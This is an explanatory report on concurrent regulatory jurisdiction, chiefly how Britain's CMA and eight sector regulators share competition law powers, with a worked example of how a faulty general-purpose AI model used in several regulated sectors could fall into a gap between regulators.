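# Concurrent jurisdiction between regulators as a model for overseeing general-purpose AI used in many sectors

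## What is concurrent jurisdiction, and why does general-purpose AI raise the question?

Under concurrent jurisdiction, two or more public authorities may each lawfully act on the same conduct. This is common in energy, water, telecommunications and finance. There, the regulator for one industry (a sector regulator) works alongside authorities that apply one kind of law, such as competition or data protection law, across the economy (cross-sector authorities). In the United States, some sharing of powers is close to normal. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, a study of policymaking between agencies, cites a 2016 count by Farhang and Yaver in which the average law gives powers to almost three executive agencies.

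General-purpose AI raises the question of concurrent jurisdiction because one model can do many different tasks. A bank, a phone company and a water company can all use the same model from one company at the same time, while the public also uses it directly. Each of those industries has a regulator with some claim to look into what the model does there. Regulators have shared jobs of this sort for decades, with mixed results.

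### Exclusive, divided and concurrent jurisdiction

Exclusive competence means that only one authority may act on a given matter under a given law. Among US federal agencies, only the Environmental Protection Agency decides whether to register a new insecticide. Jurisdiction is divided when several authorities are each responsible for a separate part of a larger field. The Interior Department, for example, is responsible for American salmon in fresh water, and the Commerce Department is responsible for them in salt water. Jurisdiction over prescription drug advertising is concurrent, because both the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Trade Commission can take action against the same advertiser. All three examples appear in Freeman and Rossi's *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), a survey of how American agencies work together.

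The legal scholar Jacob Gersen classified these arrangements more exactly in a 2006 article on overlapping and "underlapping" jurisdiction, and restated the scheme in *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street* (2013). A legislature dividing a policy field X between agencies P and Q makes two separate choices. Jurisdiction is exclusive if no matter belongs to both agencies (P ∩ Q is empty) and shared otherwise. It is complete if every matter belongs to at least one agency (P ∪ Q = X). If jurisdiction is exclusive, each matter has exactly one regulator when the scheme is complete and at most one when it is incomplete. If jurisdiction is shared, each matter has at least one regulator when the scheme is complete, but may have two, one or none when it is incomplete.

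In *Designing Agencies*, Gersen (2011) calls matters that two agencies both have authority over "overlap" and matters that neither has authority over "underlap". A field can have both, so the number of regulators active in an industry does not show whether they cover all of it. The boundaries of an underlap are also hard to identify in advance, because statutes are usually ambiguous there.

One alternative to concurrent jurisdiction is to give a single authority sole responsibility. Some countries did this for competition law in banking. The central bank alone enforced it, and could allow an anti-competitive merger to protect financial stability. This model is now very unusual among wealthy countries. According to the OECD's *Interactions between competition authorities and sector regulators* (2022), one reason is the risk that the same law will come to mean different things in different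 sectors. Another alternative is to merge the regulators, but Freeman and Rossi judge this rarely politically feasible. When Congress rewrote American financial regulation in 2010, it did not adopt proposals to merge the securities regulator with the commodity futures regulator.

### One law or several

Regulators with concurrent jurisdiction may enforce the same law. In Britain, for example, the general competition authority and the sector regulators can all enforce competition law. The prohibition is the same whoever enforces it, so the regulators mainly have to decide who takes each case.

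Other regulators apply different laws to the same conduct. For example, a social network might estimate its users' ages by scanning their faces. An online safety regulator would ask whether the check keeps children away from harmful material, while a data protection authority would ask whether the network may collect the scans at all. Neither regulator can close the other's case, and the network could comply with one law while breaking the other.

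Parallel laws can also conflict. In the International Competition Network's *Cooperation between Competition Authorities and Sector Regulators* (2025), the Polish competition authority describes a preliminary investigation into Apple's rule that apps must ask users for consent before tracking them. Such a rule may look like privacy protection under one law and an obstacle to rival businesses under another. In the same document, the Canadian competition authority reports that confidentiality clauses in Canada's competition and privacy laws restrict what it and the privacy commissioner can tell each other about enforcement cases. Such restrictions matter a good deal when several regulators each hold part of the evidence of a fault.

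### Three ways of sharing

A duty to consult requires one regulator to ask another for its views before deciding. Freeman and Rossi rank the American versions from weakest to strongest. When the EPA considers an application to register a pesticide, it "may consult" other agencies, which it could probably have done anyway. Before it issues general rules on pesticides, it must seek the opinions of the Secretaries of Agriculture and of Health and, if they reply within thirty days, publish their comments with its response. When the federal energy regulator licenses a hydropower dam, it can reject another federal agency's recommendation only if following it would conflict with the regulator's legal duties, and it must publish findings to support the refusal. The strongest version gives the consulted agency a veto, as when the Interior Department needs the EPA's agreement to issue rules on coal-mining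 waste.

A memorandum of understanding is a written agreement between authorities on how they will cooperate. It is often under ten pages long and typically covers who handles which cases and what information the parties share. For example, the two agencies with power over drug advertising agreed in 1954 that only one of them would proceed against any given advertiser, unless the public interest required otherwise. Courts generally cannot enforce these memoranda, even though they read like contracts, and a party that loses interest can stop cooperating. Legislators sometimes require one anyway. Gersen notes that in the 2010 reform, Congress ordered the commodity futures regulator and the energy regulator to negotiate a memorandum on conflicts over their shared jurisdiction.

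Under a lead-regulator rule, one authority handles a firm or a case on behalf of every authority with an interest in it. Companies that wanted to build a power line across federal land in the United States used to apply to one agency after another. In 2006 nine agencies signed a memorandum that put the Energy Department in the lead, but applicants still had to go to each agency in turn. A second memorandum, in 2009, gave the lead to the departments that manage the land and added deadlines and a single case file. Freeman and Rossi see this as a sign that agencies may need someone above them to make such an agreement work. The episode also suggests that naming a lead agency achieves little unless the other agencies change how they handle their own part.

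Agencies often cooperate without any of these devices. For example, officials from several American departments met regularly over lunch for twenty-five years to discuss problems they had in common.

### Gaps, forum shopping and duplication

A gap exists when no authority has the power to act on harmful conduct, or when authorities that have the power do not use it. Gersen calls the first kind underlap. American finance before 2010 had underlap alongside a great deal of overlap. Several federal regulators might supervise the same bank, while certain nonbank financial firms escaped regulation.

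The practical gap is less obvious. Gersen explains that adding a second regulator may not make action more likely, because enforcement takes money and staff, and an agency that wants a rule enforced may still prefer that the other agency bear the expense. The volunteer's dilemma, a model from game theory, shows the size of the effect. Suppose each agency values enforcement at b, whoever does the work, and the agency that does it pays c, which is less than b. A lone agency always acts, because b − c is positive. Now suppose there are two agencies, neither knows the other's plans, and each holds back with probability q. Acting is worth b − c, and waiting is worth b(1 − q) on average, because it brings b only if the other agency acts. The two options are equally good when q = c/b. If c is half of b, each agency waits half the time, and in a quarter of cases neither acts.

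In practice, regulators can talk to each other, and a regulator with a strong sense of its own mission may not think this way. Consultation duties and memoranda are partly meant to remove the guesswork.

Shared jurisdiction may discourage forum shopping, in which a firm arranges its affairs so that a regulator it prefers is responsible for it. American banks could choose exclusive supervision by the weakest regulator. In *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, Camacho and Glicksman (2019) suggest that more overlap might have prevented this, because a bank gains little from picking a lenient regulator if a stricter one can still act. By that reasoning, a lead-regulator rule could bring the problem back, since the choice of leader would again determine how strictly the firm is supervised.

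The drawback of concurrent jurisdiction is duplication. Two authorities may build two inspection teams, ask a firm for the same documents twice, or issue contradictory orders. Fifteen federal agencies have a role in American food safety, and government auditors concluded in 2008 that the system suffered from inconsistent oversight, poor coordination and wasted resources. Some duplication is still worthwhile. Freeman and Rossi count insurance against any one agency's failure among the advantages of shared powers.

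### One model in four places

In AI regulation, a model is a trained component that can do many tasks. An AI system is a product or service built on a model, such as a chat assistant or a credit-scoring tool. A provider is a company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its own work. One company can hold several of these roles.

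If Company A developed a general-purpose model and four systems ran on it, each system would interest a different set of authorities in most countries.

| AI system | Provider of the system | Deployer | Authorities that might act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat assistant | Company A | None; the public uses it directly | Consumer protection, data protection, online safety |
| Loan-assessment tool | The bank, which built it on A's model | The bank | Financial regulator, data protection, equality body |
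| Customer service agent | The phone company, which built it on A's model | The phone company | Telecoms regulator, consumer protection, data protection |
| Tool for running the water network | Company A | The water company | Water regulator, drinking-water inspectors |

Company A updates the model, and the new version treats missing numbers as zeros. The chat assistant adds up a family's budget in which the rent is missing and reports plenty of money to spare. At the bank, the tool recommends refusing an applicant who forgot to attach the March payslip, because it counts their March income as zero. The phone company's agent finds no record yet of a payment made yesterday and warns the customer that the line will be cut off. In the water network, a pressure sensor drops out for a minute, the tool reads the pressure as zero, and the pumps run harder until an old main bursts.

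The regulators would see four unrelated problems: bad advice, odd loan refusals, rude treatment of customers and a flooded street. Each could press the firm it oversees to stop using the tool or check its results, which would limit the damage in one place but would not repair the model. Company A controls the model, and the bank and the phone company may be unable to find out what the update changed.

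A financial regulator may be able to inspect the model itself if its powers extend to Company A as a supplier to the bank. A data protection authority can ask questions only so far as the model handles personal data, which is of little help when the data come from a pressure sensor. In the EU, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models directly. In a country without such a body, perhaps nobody has clear authority over the model as such. Regulators' powers would then overlap on the four uses but leave the model in underlap, and giving regulators more power over the firms that use AI would not close that gap.

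Even if four regulators, one for each use, could lawfully examine the model, each would have reason to wait for another to act. An inspection would be expensive and require rare skills, and if one regulator paid for it, the other three would benefit without paying. With n regulators in the calculation above, the chance that nobody acts is (c/b) raised to the power n/(n − 1). If the inspection costs half of what it is worth to each regulator, that chance is 25 per cent for two regulators and about 40 per cent for four. A rule naming one regulator in advance would remove the reason to wait, provided that regulator has the staff to do the inspection.

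## How do British regulators share one competition law?

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition law across the British economy and shares this work with eight sector regulators. For each case, the authorities that could take it must agree which of them will before any of them opens a formal investigation. If they cannot agree, the CMA decides.

All nine enforce the same two prohibitions in the Competition Act 1998. Chapter I prohibits agreements between businesses that restrict competition, such as a deal between rivals to charge the same price. Chapter II prohibits a business with a dominant position from abusing it. For example, the energy regulator Ofgem investigated whether Scotia Gas Networks was shutting out rivals by refusing to take over high-pressure gas connections that other companies had built. The company promised to publish and follow a framework for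 assessing such connections. Ofgem closed the case in December 2025 without deciding whether the company had broken the law.

The CMA's *Annual report on concurrency for 2026* (2026), which describes that case, lists the eight regulators and their sectors.

| Sector regulator | Where it can enforce competition law |
|---|---|
| Civil Aviation Authority | Airports and air traffic services |
| Ofcom | Broadcasting, electronic communications and post |
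| Ofgem | Electricity and gas in Great Britain |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Financial services, and claims management in Great Britain |
| Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) | Payment systems |
| Office of Rail and Road | Railway services |
| Ofwat | Water and sewerage in England and Wales |
| Northern Ireland Authority for Utility Regulation | Electricity, gas, water and sewerage in Northern Ireland |

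The list changes from time to time. When the current arrangements began in April 2014, it included Monitor, a health regulator for England, but neither of the two financial regulators. The government now plans to merge the PSR into the FCA and to combine Ofwat's work with that of several other water bodies.

### How the authorities allocate a case

The Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 changed how these authorities share their powers. According to the CMA's *Review of the competition concurrency arrangements* (2024), the reforms aimed to make better use of the powers in the regulated sectors and to improve coordination between the authorities that hold them. *The Competition Act 1998 (Concurrency) Regulations 2014* (2014) contain the procedure for individual cases.

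Suppose Ofcom receives a complaint that a dominant phone company is blocking rival payment apps on its network. The CMA also has jurisdiction, and the FCA and the PSR may too, because the apps handle payments. Ofcom can send details of the suspected breach to the other three straight away. Before it opens a formal investigation, it must give written notice of its plan to every authority that it thinks has or may have jurisdiction. The four must then agree which of them will take the case, and the CMA confirms the choice in writing.

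The CMA's guidance lists factors for making this choice. Sarah Cardell (2026), the CMA's chief executive, cited several of them in a letter about a payments case: knowledge of the sector, earlier contact with the companies or the people complaining, and experience with the business under suspicion. In the phone company's case, these factors could point to different regulators, because Ofcom would know the company better but the PSR would know more about how payment apps work.

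If the authorities cannot agree on who should take a case within a "reasonable time", which the Regulations leave undefined, the CMA gives notice that it will decide. The others have five working days to send written arguments. The CMA must decide, and give its reasons, within ten working days of its notice. It can choose itself only if it is satisfied that this would promote competition for the benefit of consumers. The CMA can therefore decide disputes over cases that it could take itself. An outside referee would know less about competition cases and would probably take longer than two weeks, though it might look fairer.

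Until the authorities agree or the CMA decides, none of them may open a formal investigation. Afterwards, only the chosen authority may use its Competition Act powers in that case. This spares the phone company two investigations under the same law, but Ofcom could still enforce telecoms rules against it while the PSR ran the competition case. The drawback is that any formal investigation has to wait while the authorities negotiate.

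The authority with the case has to keep the others informed. All nine must have arrangements for sharing drafts of important documents before they issue them. These include the statement of objections, which sets out the case against a company, as well as interim orders, promises the authority intends to accept from the company, and final decisions. An authority that wants to drop a case must share a draft of that decision too. The others have no veto, but they can object if a draft interprets the law differently from their own decisions. This reduces the risk raised by the OECD that one law will mean different things in different sectors. Authorities can also lend each other staff, who then have the powers of the borrowing authority's own officers. For example, Ofcom could borrow a payments specialist.

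Regulators can agree to transfer a case. If Ofcom discovered that the real obstacle lay in the rules of a payment system, it could agree with the PSR to hand the case over. The CMA can also take a case from a sector regulator that wants to keep it, but only if this would promote competition for the benefit of consumers. The CMA must first consult the regulator and explain its reasons. In both kinds of transfer, the company gets at least ten working days to comment, unless it does not yet know about the investigation. The CMA can no longer take over a case once the regulator has issued a statement of objections, by which point the regulator has committed itself to the case and the company has had to start preparing its defence.

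The health service used to be an exception. The CMA could take a case from Monitor only if the case was not mainly about NHS care in England. In 2022, Parliament removed that exception and ended Monitor's role in the concurrency arrangements.

These rules apply only when at least one authority wants to bring a case. A regulator that would rather someone else paid for an investigation can choose not to write the first letter. The CMA can then open a case itself, but the Regulations give it no power to order a sector regulator to investigate. The Regulations therefore solve only part of the waiting problem described in the previous section, because regulators no longer have to guess whether another authority has started a case, but each may still hope that another will.

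### Pressure to use the shared powers

A sector regulator can usually act against a company without using competition law. Ofwat, for example, can enforce water law directly, which may be simpler than proving that a water company abused a dominant position. But before using certain sector powers, a regulator must consider whether it would be more appropriate to proceed under the Competition Act. This duty, which regulators call the primacy obligation, is meant to stop them from automatically choosing the rules they know best. The 2013 Act strengthened it.

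In the year to March 2026, the obligation applied to decisions by four of the eight regulators, and none of the four switched to competition law as a result. Ofwat considered whether to use competition law before it concluded two enforcement cases against Thames Water in May 2025, and decided that the cases concerned the company's duties under water law, not competition. The Office of Rail and Road also considered using it against Northern Trains, which had breached its licence over disability awareness training for staff, but did not think the failure could breach the Competition Act.

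In cases like these, the obligation requires little more than a brief note on file. It matters more when either law could deal with the problem, though the regulator still chooses which to use. The CMA must report each case in which a regulator could have used the Competition Act but decided that other powers were more appropriate. It recorded three such decisions in the seven years to March 2026.

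Sector law can also rule out competition claims. In one case, a claimant seeking to represent a large group argued that six water companies had abused dominant positions by understating the number of pollution incidents in their areas. In March 2025, the Competition Appeal Tribunal refused to let the case go ahead because the Water Industry Act 1991 excludes certain private claims. The Court of Appeal dismissed an appeal in March 2026. Ofwat took part in both proceedings to explain the regulatory system.

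The 2013 Act also lets the Secretary of State remove a sector regulator's shared competition powers by order, if this would promote competition for the benefit of consumers. Ministers can use this as a threat against inactive regulators, though no regulator has lost its powers in this way. The threat is blunt, since removing Ofcom's powers would leave the CMA to handle every telecoms competition case without the regulator that knows the industry best.

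### Memoranda and the UK Competition Network

The CMA has a memorandum of understanding with each sector regulator. Unlike the American memorandum on drug advertising, these memoranda do not have to settle who takes a case, because the Regulations already do that. A regulator that stopped following its memorandum would still have to notify the others and wait for a decision.

The nine authorities also belong to the UK Competition Network, where their staff discuss cases and methods. In October 2025, they held a workshop on how to find possible cases and decide which to pursue. The CMA showed how it searches public procurement data for signs that bidders have secretly coordinated their offers. The authorities also second staff to one another. In the year to March 2026, there were three active secondments between the CMA and the sector regulators for work on competition projects.

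### Recurring payments: three authorities decide not to investigate

In January 2026, the FCA, the PSR and the CMA had to decide how to respond to a plan for a new kind of payment. Under the plan, a customer could authorise a payment company to take varying amounts from a bank account, for example to pay an energy bill. The payment company would need to connect to the customer's bank and would pay it an access fee for each transaction. UK Payments Initiative, an industry organisation, intended to set one fee for every bank in the scheme. Because the banks compete with each other, an agreement to charge the same fee could breach Chapter I.

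The companies funding the organisation asked the regulators for reassurance. In a joint statement, *Commercial Variable Recurring Payments*, the FCA and PSR said they would not prioritise an investigation for the time being. Both regulators and the government supported the scheme, and the regulators argued that payment companies, shops and customers would adopt it only if enough others did. They also expected new legislation on such fees and did not want to pre-empt it. The scheme would also start small, with payments to financial firms, utilities and government. By one estimate, these would make up about 1.2 per cent of the market for recurring payments after five years.

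The scheme also had to let an independent committee set the fee, and no bank or payment company in the scheme could attend the committee's meetings. The committee had to follow pricing principles agreed with the FCA and the PSR, and members had to be free to join rival schemes. The two regulators did not decide whether the fee was lawful, and they kept the right to open an investigation if circumstances changed. Their position lasts until July 2027 or until new legislation takes effect, whichever comes first.

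The statement did not bind the CMA, which could still have opened its own case. The regulators had consulted CMA officials while drafting it, and on 15 January they wrote to ask for the CMA's position, citing the shared powers as the reason (FCA and PSR, *Open Banking commercial Variable Recurring Payments*, 2026). Cardell replied the next day that the CMA did not intend to take a different position. It considered the FCA and the PSR better placed to judge the matter because they knew the sector, led the government's work on such payments and had worked closely with the industry on the fee.

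A promise not to investigate protects a business much less if another authority can still investigate. One letter would have been enough if only one authority had jurisdiction. The companies instead needed three authorities to agree, although the CMA's quick reply suggests that officials had settled most of it beforehand. The three letters still left the companies open to private claims from customers or rivals under the Competition Act.

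One weakness of the decision is that the CMA deferred to the two regulators partly because they worked closely with the industry. They had publicly supported a central price and agreed the principles for setting it, so they were judging a plan they had helped to shape. The CMA had no part in designing the fee and might have been better placed to spot a problem with it. However, an investigation at that stage could have ended a small scheme before anyone knew whether it did harm. If the fee turns out to be harmful, the decision will have left a gap, because three authorities had the power to act and chose not to. Each knew what the others had decided, though, unlike the agencies in the volunteer's dilemma.

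### Cloud services: a supplier to every sector

Banks, phone companies, water companies, hospitals and many AI developers rent computing power and storage from cloud providers, so cloud services do not belong to any one regulated sector. Ofcom began looking into them because of its responsibility for communications, using powers under the Enterprise Act 2002. That Act lets the CMA and the sector regulators study a market that may be working badly, even if no company has broken the law. A sector regulator can then refer the market to the CMA, but only the CMA can carry out the full investigation and impose remedies. The 2014 Regulations do not cover this work, and the legal duties to consult are less detailed.

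After a year-long study, Ofcom referred cloud services to the CMA on 5 October 2023. Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained* describes two of Ofcom's main concerns. Cloud providers charged customers "egress fees" to move their data to a competitor, which could discourage them from switching. Customers also had to rework their data and applications to run them on another provider's cloud.

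The CMA reported on 31 July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft both had significant market power, each with up to 40 per cent of British customers' spending on cloud services. Egress fees and technical obstacles made it hard to switch between providers or use several at once. The CMA also found that Microsoft, which sells business software as well as cloud services, charged Amazon and Google much more for some of this software than it charged customers of its own cloud. A company that relied on the software would therefore pay more to run it on a rival's cloud.

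The independent group that led the investigation imposed no remedies but recommended that the CMA's board consider investigating both companies for "strategic market status". Under a 2024 law, this designation lets the CMA, and no other regulator, set binding rules for a powerful digital company.

The board followed the recommendation only in part. On 31 March, in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), it announced an investigation into Microsoft's business software, but none into either company's cloud services. The investigation would allow the CMA to deal with Microsoft's software prices, on which it had seen no material progress. The board also wanted to act while companies were building AI assistants into office software, so that customers could still choose assistants from other suppliers.

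On egress fees and technical obstacles, the board relied on voluntary changes. Both companies agreed to let British customers who switched provider move their data free of charge for at least 180 days, up from 60 days at Microsoft and 90 at Amazon. Customers who used several clouds at once would pay no more than the cost of moving data between them. The CMA cannot enforce these commitments, which Tech Policy Press described as non-binding, but both companies promised to write the new fee terms into their contracts with British customers, who could then enforce those terms. Some of the changes extended to Britain what the companies were already doing to comply with the EU's Data Act, so the CMA's bargaining power was not the only reason for them.

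Kip Meek, who had chaired the investigation, was "very supportive" of the decision to investigate Microsoft's software, according to The Stack. The Balanced Economy Project, a campaign group, also called the decision a step in the right direction but complained that it came three and a half years after Ofcom began its study. The CMA opened the Microsoft investigation on 14 May 2026 and proposed on 16 October to designate the company. It published a progress report on cloud services the same day. The CMA now believes that Amazon and Microsoft can do more to improve customers' choice, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). In November it began asking cloud developers for evidence about two of the technical tools they use.

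The CMA has until 13 February 2027 to make its final decision on Microsoft (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026). That deadline is three years and four months after Ofcom's referral. Designation alone would not change Microsoft's prices, because the CMA would still have to write rules for the company and consult on them.

Ofcom identified the problem but could not have solved it alone. The case-allocation rules would not have helped much, since the other sector regulators were no better equipped to deal with a supplier to the whole economy. The referral worked because it moved the case to the CMA, whose powers cover Amazon and Microsoft whoever their customers are. Most of the delay came after the handover, because the CMA's procedures were long and it decided to begin a second investigation under a different law.

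The government may weaken the power that Ofcom used to refer cloud services to the CMA. In January 2026 it proposed that sector regulators should only be able to recommend that the CMA review a market, rather than refer the market to it. Ofcom's referral obliged the CMA to investigate cloud services, but the CMA could turn down a recommendation. The change might spare the CMA work it considers unimportant, but it would also make a regulator that noticed a fault in a shared supplier more dependent on the CMA's priorities.

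The CMA works across sectors, but its remit is narrow. Cloud customers worry about outages as well as prices, and competition can help by making it easier to use a second provider. But in its March decision, the CMA left it to the government to decide how resilient the market should be. Financial regulators have separate powers over suppliers that many banks depend on. A faulty AI model could fall outside the CMA's competition powers in the same way. The CMA could investigate Company A, from the earlier example, if it had restricted competition, but treating missing numbers as zeros would not be sufficient grounds.

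## Did sharing the power lead to more enforcement?

In the ten years after the 2014 reforms, British sector regulators made eight decisions that a company had broken competition law, up from two in the ten years before. The regulators already shared the power to enforce competition law before 2014, so these figures compare an older form of concurrent jurisdiction with a more closely coordinated one. They do not show that sharing the power itself led to more enforcement.

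The CMA published both figures in December 2024, in its review of the reforms' first ten years. For the review, it received 13 written responses from sector regulators, businesses, trade bodies and legal advisers, held a roundtable, and met regulators, lawyers and economists separately. Most participants supported the arrangements. The CMA concluded that there would probably be less enforcement in the regulated sectors if it held the powers alone, but accepted that nobody could be certain.

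This evidence consists largely of opinions from people within the system, and the CMA was judging an arrangement that it leads. At least four of the 13 responses came from regulators that would lose powers under the alternative. The FCA, in its *Financial Conduct Authority response*, called its experience of the powers positive. The Office of Rail and Road, or ORR (2023), said they had helped it get better value for passengers and taxpayers. The CMA's interest is less clear. It would have gained sole control under the alternative, so its conclusion was hardly a bid for power, but it had little reason to report that ten years of its leadership had achieved nothing.

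### What the counts can show

The CMA's review lists each authority's completed work in the regulated sectors over the ten years. In a commitments decision, an authority accepts promises from a company, as in the Scotia Gas Networks case.

| Authority | Infringement decisions | Commitments decisions | Market investigation references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| FCA | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Ofgem | 1 | 3 | 1 |
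| Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| PSR | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ORR | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ofwat | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Northern Ireland Authority for Utility Regulation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CMA, in regulated sectors only | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The regulators made eight infringement decisions in ten years, an average of one each. Three came from the FCA and the PSR, which gained the powers only after the reforms had begun. The other regulators' total rose from two to five.

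Numbers this small can change a lot by chance. Suppose the reforms made no difference, so that each of the ten decisions was equally likely to fall in either decade. Eight or more would still fall in the later decade about 5 per cent of the time. Without the FCA and the PSR there are seven decisions, and five or more of those would fall in the later decade about 23 per cent of the time.

The evidence of an increase is even weaker for market investigation references. Sector regulators made two in the ten years to 2011 and three in the ten years to 2024. This comparison leaves out the years between the two periods. One of the three came from the FCA, so the older regulators made two in each period.

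Even a larger rise in cases would not show that sharing the power caused it. The CMA replaced two older authorities in 2014, regulators came under a stronger duty to consider competition law first, and the FCA built up a large competition team. Any of these changes could have produced more cases, and the review includes no comparison with similar industries where one authority enforced the law alone.

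*A decade of enhanced concurrent competition enforcement*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, compares the eight decisions with the CMA's total of 40 over the same period. The firm suggests that some might still find eight too low, since the regulated sectors account for about a quarter of the British economy. However, two of the CMA's 40 decisions also concerned regulated sectors, so these sectors accounted for ten of the 48 decisions, or about 21 per cent, which is close to their share of the economy. That share is a poor guide to how many cases there should be, though, because regulated sectors contain many dominant companies that could abuse their position and also many rules that may stop them from doing so.

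A low count of infringement decisions can even reflect a sensible choice, because a regulator can use rules that don't add to the count to prevent abuse. In 2021 Ofcom found that BT could use its control of underground ducts and telegraph poles to keep rival broadband networks out. It required BT's network business to let rivals use the ducts and poles, and limited what it could charge them, instead of waiting for BT to abuse its position and then opening a competition case. Ofcom expected these rules to be quicker to enforce and to give rivals more confidence to invest.

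The CMA also argued that the counts leave out less formal work. Between 2015 and the review, the FCA sent 59 letters asking financial firms to deal with specific competition concerns and 44 letters explaining the law. According to the FCA, many firms changed their behaviour sooner than they would have after a formal investigation. But in the year to March 2026, no authority sent any such letters in the regulated sectors.

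There were also few formal cases that year, according to the CMA's latest annual report. Two of the eight sector regulators used their Competition Act enforcement powers, and neither they nor the CMA made an infringement decision in the regulated sectors. The FCA opened the only four new investigations in those sectors, all about the funding and use of PayPal's digital wallet. These cases take several years, so one year is too short to establish a decline, but the reforms have not produced a steady flow of decisions.

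### Why regulators might hold back

A minority of participants in the CMA's review thought sharing the powers reduced enforcement. A sector regulator has other work, such as rail safety or the security of energy supplies, which can crowd out competition cases. It also deals with the same companies for years and needs their cooperation, so accusing one of breaking the law can damage the working relationship. A few participants said they had seen regulators take companies' interests into account when deciding whether to use the powers. Staff who seldom bring competition cases are also less sure how one will end and may prefer to use rules they know. The CMA may leave a sector alone because a specialist regulator is already there.

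The CMA accepted that some of these pressures exist and that a single authority might benefit from economies of scale, but it thought other effects were stronger. In its view, sector regulators notice problems that an outsider would miss, bring extra staff, and take cases that matter in their industry but that the CMA would probably not choose. The last claim is hard to check. The CAA's only infringement decision, in 2016, concerned parking at East Midlands Airport. The CMA made its own decision about parking at Heathrow a year later, so it might also have taken the East Midlands case, even if that case looks small for a national authority.

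The CMA has never used its power to take a case away from a sector regulator. It says it has raised concerns with regulators on several occasions and resolved them through discussion. This is plausible, because a regulator that knows it could lose a case has reason to listen, but the CMA would have the same record if it were reluctant to offend its partners. Its two infringement decisions in regulated sectors are similarly hard to interpret. So low a number could reflect deference to the regulators, or it could mean that the case-allocation rules were sending cases to the regulators that knew the industries best.

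### When a second authority helps

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic argument for overlapping agencies in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). A car has two braking circuits so that it can still stop if one fails. Landau argued that government could become more reliable in the same way, provided that one part's failure did not cause the other's.

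Suppose two authorities work independently and each catches 60 per cent of violations. Both miss a violation 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of the time, so together they catch 84 per cent.

Now suppose each authority relaxes because the other exists, and catches only 30 per cent of violations. Both miss a violation 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of the time, so together they catch 51 per cent, less than the 60 per cent a single diligent authority would catch. Two authorities still catch more than one if each catches at least about 37 per cent. If only one relaxes to 30 per cent, together they catch 72 per cent. The critics' argument therefore depends on both authorities relaxing substantially.

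In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003), Michael Ting modelled mathematically how much effort agencies choose to make and when they leave the work to each other, as in the volunteer's dilemma. He found that extra agencies help a politician most when no agency shares the politician's aims, and less when one already does. In Britain, promoting competition is the CMA's only statutory duty, whereas sector regulators have several. By Ting's reasoning, a minister who mainly wanted competition enforcement might gain little from sharing the power with sector regulators.

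The 84 per cent also depends on the authorities missing different violations. If both caught the same 60 per cent, the second would add nothing. British authorities are only partly independent in this sense, because the CMA's cartel hotline and its leniency programme, which rewards companies for confessing, are an important source of cases for the sector regulators too. A regulator's daily contact with its industry is a more useful backup because it can reveal violations that nobody reports to the hotline.

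A fair comparison would also give the single authority the money spent on the second. With twice the staff, it might catch far more than 60 per cent. The case for sharing the power then depends on the regulators' different knowledge, and on the chance that one will act when the other has decided not to.

### Regulators that seldom use the powers

Such a backup needs people who know how to run a case. The CMA found that the FCA and Ofcom had relatively many suitable staff and the other six regulators had fewer. Even Ofgem, with about 1,500 employees, told the CMA it struggled to keep enough competition specialists. Its investigators work on every kind of enforcement, so they may go a long time without a competition case. Ofgem also found competition specialists hard to recruit, so it decided to train its own staff instead.

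The shortage can make itself worse. A regulator that has not brought a case for years must retrain its staff or pay outside lawyers before it brings another. The added expense makes the case easier to put off, and the staff then lose more practice. A water regulator that had to inspect an AI model only once every few years could have the same trouble.

Some regulators also have few cases they could bring. The CAA's competition powers exclude airlines and cover an airport car park only if it is part of the terminal or people can walk from it to the terminal. The CMA recommended that the government consider widening these powers, which would give the CAA's specialists more work.

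The CMA considered creating a central pool of competition staff for all the regulators, but decided that it would be expensive and might weaken knowledge of each industry. It instead recommended that regulators lend each other more staff, which is cheaper but works only if some regulator has suitable staff to spare. Macfarlanes doubted that lending would be enough, noting that even the FCA, with its large team, had completed only two cases in nearly ten years. Staff shortages therefore cannot fully explain why there were so few cases. Another law firm, CMS, found in *UK competition law enforcement* (2025) that regulators in every sector tended to use other tools, such as sector rules and warning letters, before formal competition powers.

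### The 2026 proposals

In January 2026 the Department for Business and Trade proposed, in *Refining our competition regime*, to replace the present two stages of market study and market investigation with a single review lasting up to 24 months, or 30 in some circumstances. The proposals do not concern the power to find infringements. Sector regulators could still study markets themselves, but would lose the power to make a binding referral to the CMA, which Ofcom used for cloud services. The CMA would have to respond to their recommendations by a deadline. It already has to respond within 90 days when the FCA or Ofcom recommends that it use its digital markets powers.

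The department wants the CMA to have more control over its resources, and the CMA agrees. In its response, *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation*, it objected that its board decides which market investigations the CMA starts itself but has no control over those that sector regulators refer. Each investigation takes a large team one to two years. Still, three references in ten years are not a heavy burden, and some problems need powers that only the CMA has. Ofgem referred the energy market in 2014 partly because the CMA could order structural reforms that Ofgem could not.

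The change would also remove some of the redundancy that Landau valued. At present, either the CMA or the sector regulator can start an investigation, so a market goes uninvestigated only if both decide against it. Under the proposal, a refusal by the CMA alone would be enough to prevent an investigation.

Companies sometimes make binding promises to avoid a reference to the CMA. The CAA (2026) was concerned that they might offer less if the regulator could only recommend a reference. More problems might then need a full investigation, which would add to the CMA's work. The CAA suggested letting the CMA decide how and when to investigate, but not whether to. That would address much of the CMA's concern about resources and keep the pressure on companies. The department called this leverage important and promised to work with regulators to retain it.

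Another proposal would let sector regulators take over supervising remedies that the CMA has imposed in their industries, if both sides agreed. The CMA and the CAA both support this. It would reduce duplication but give more work to a regulator with few competition staff.

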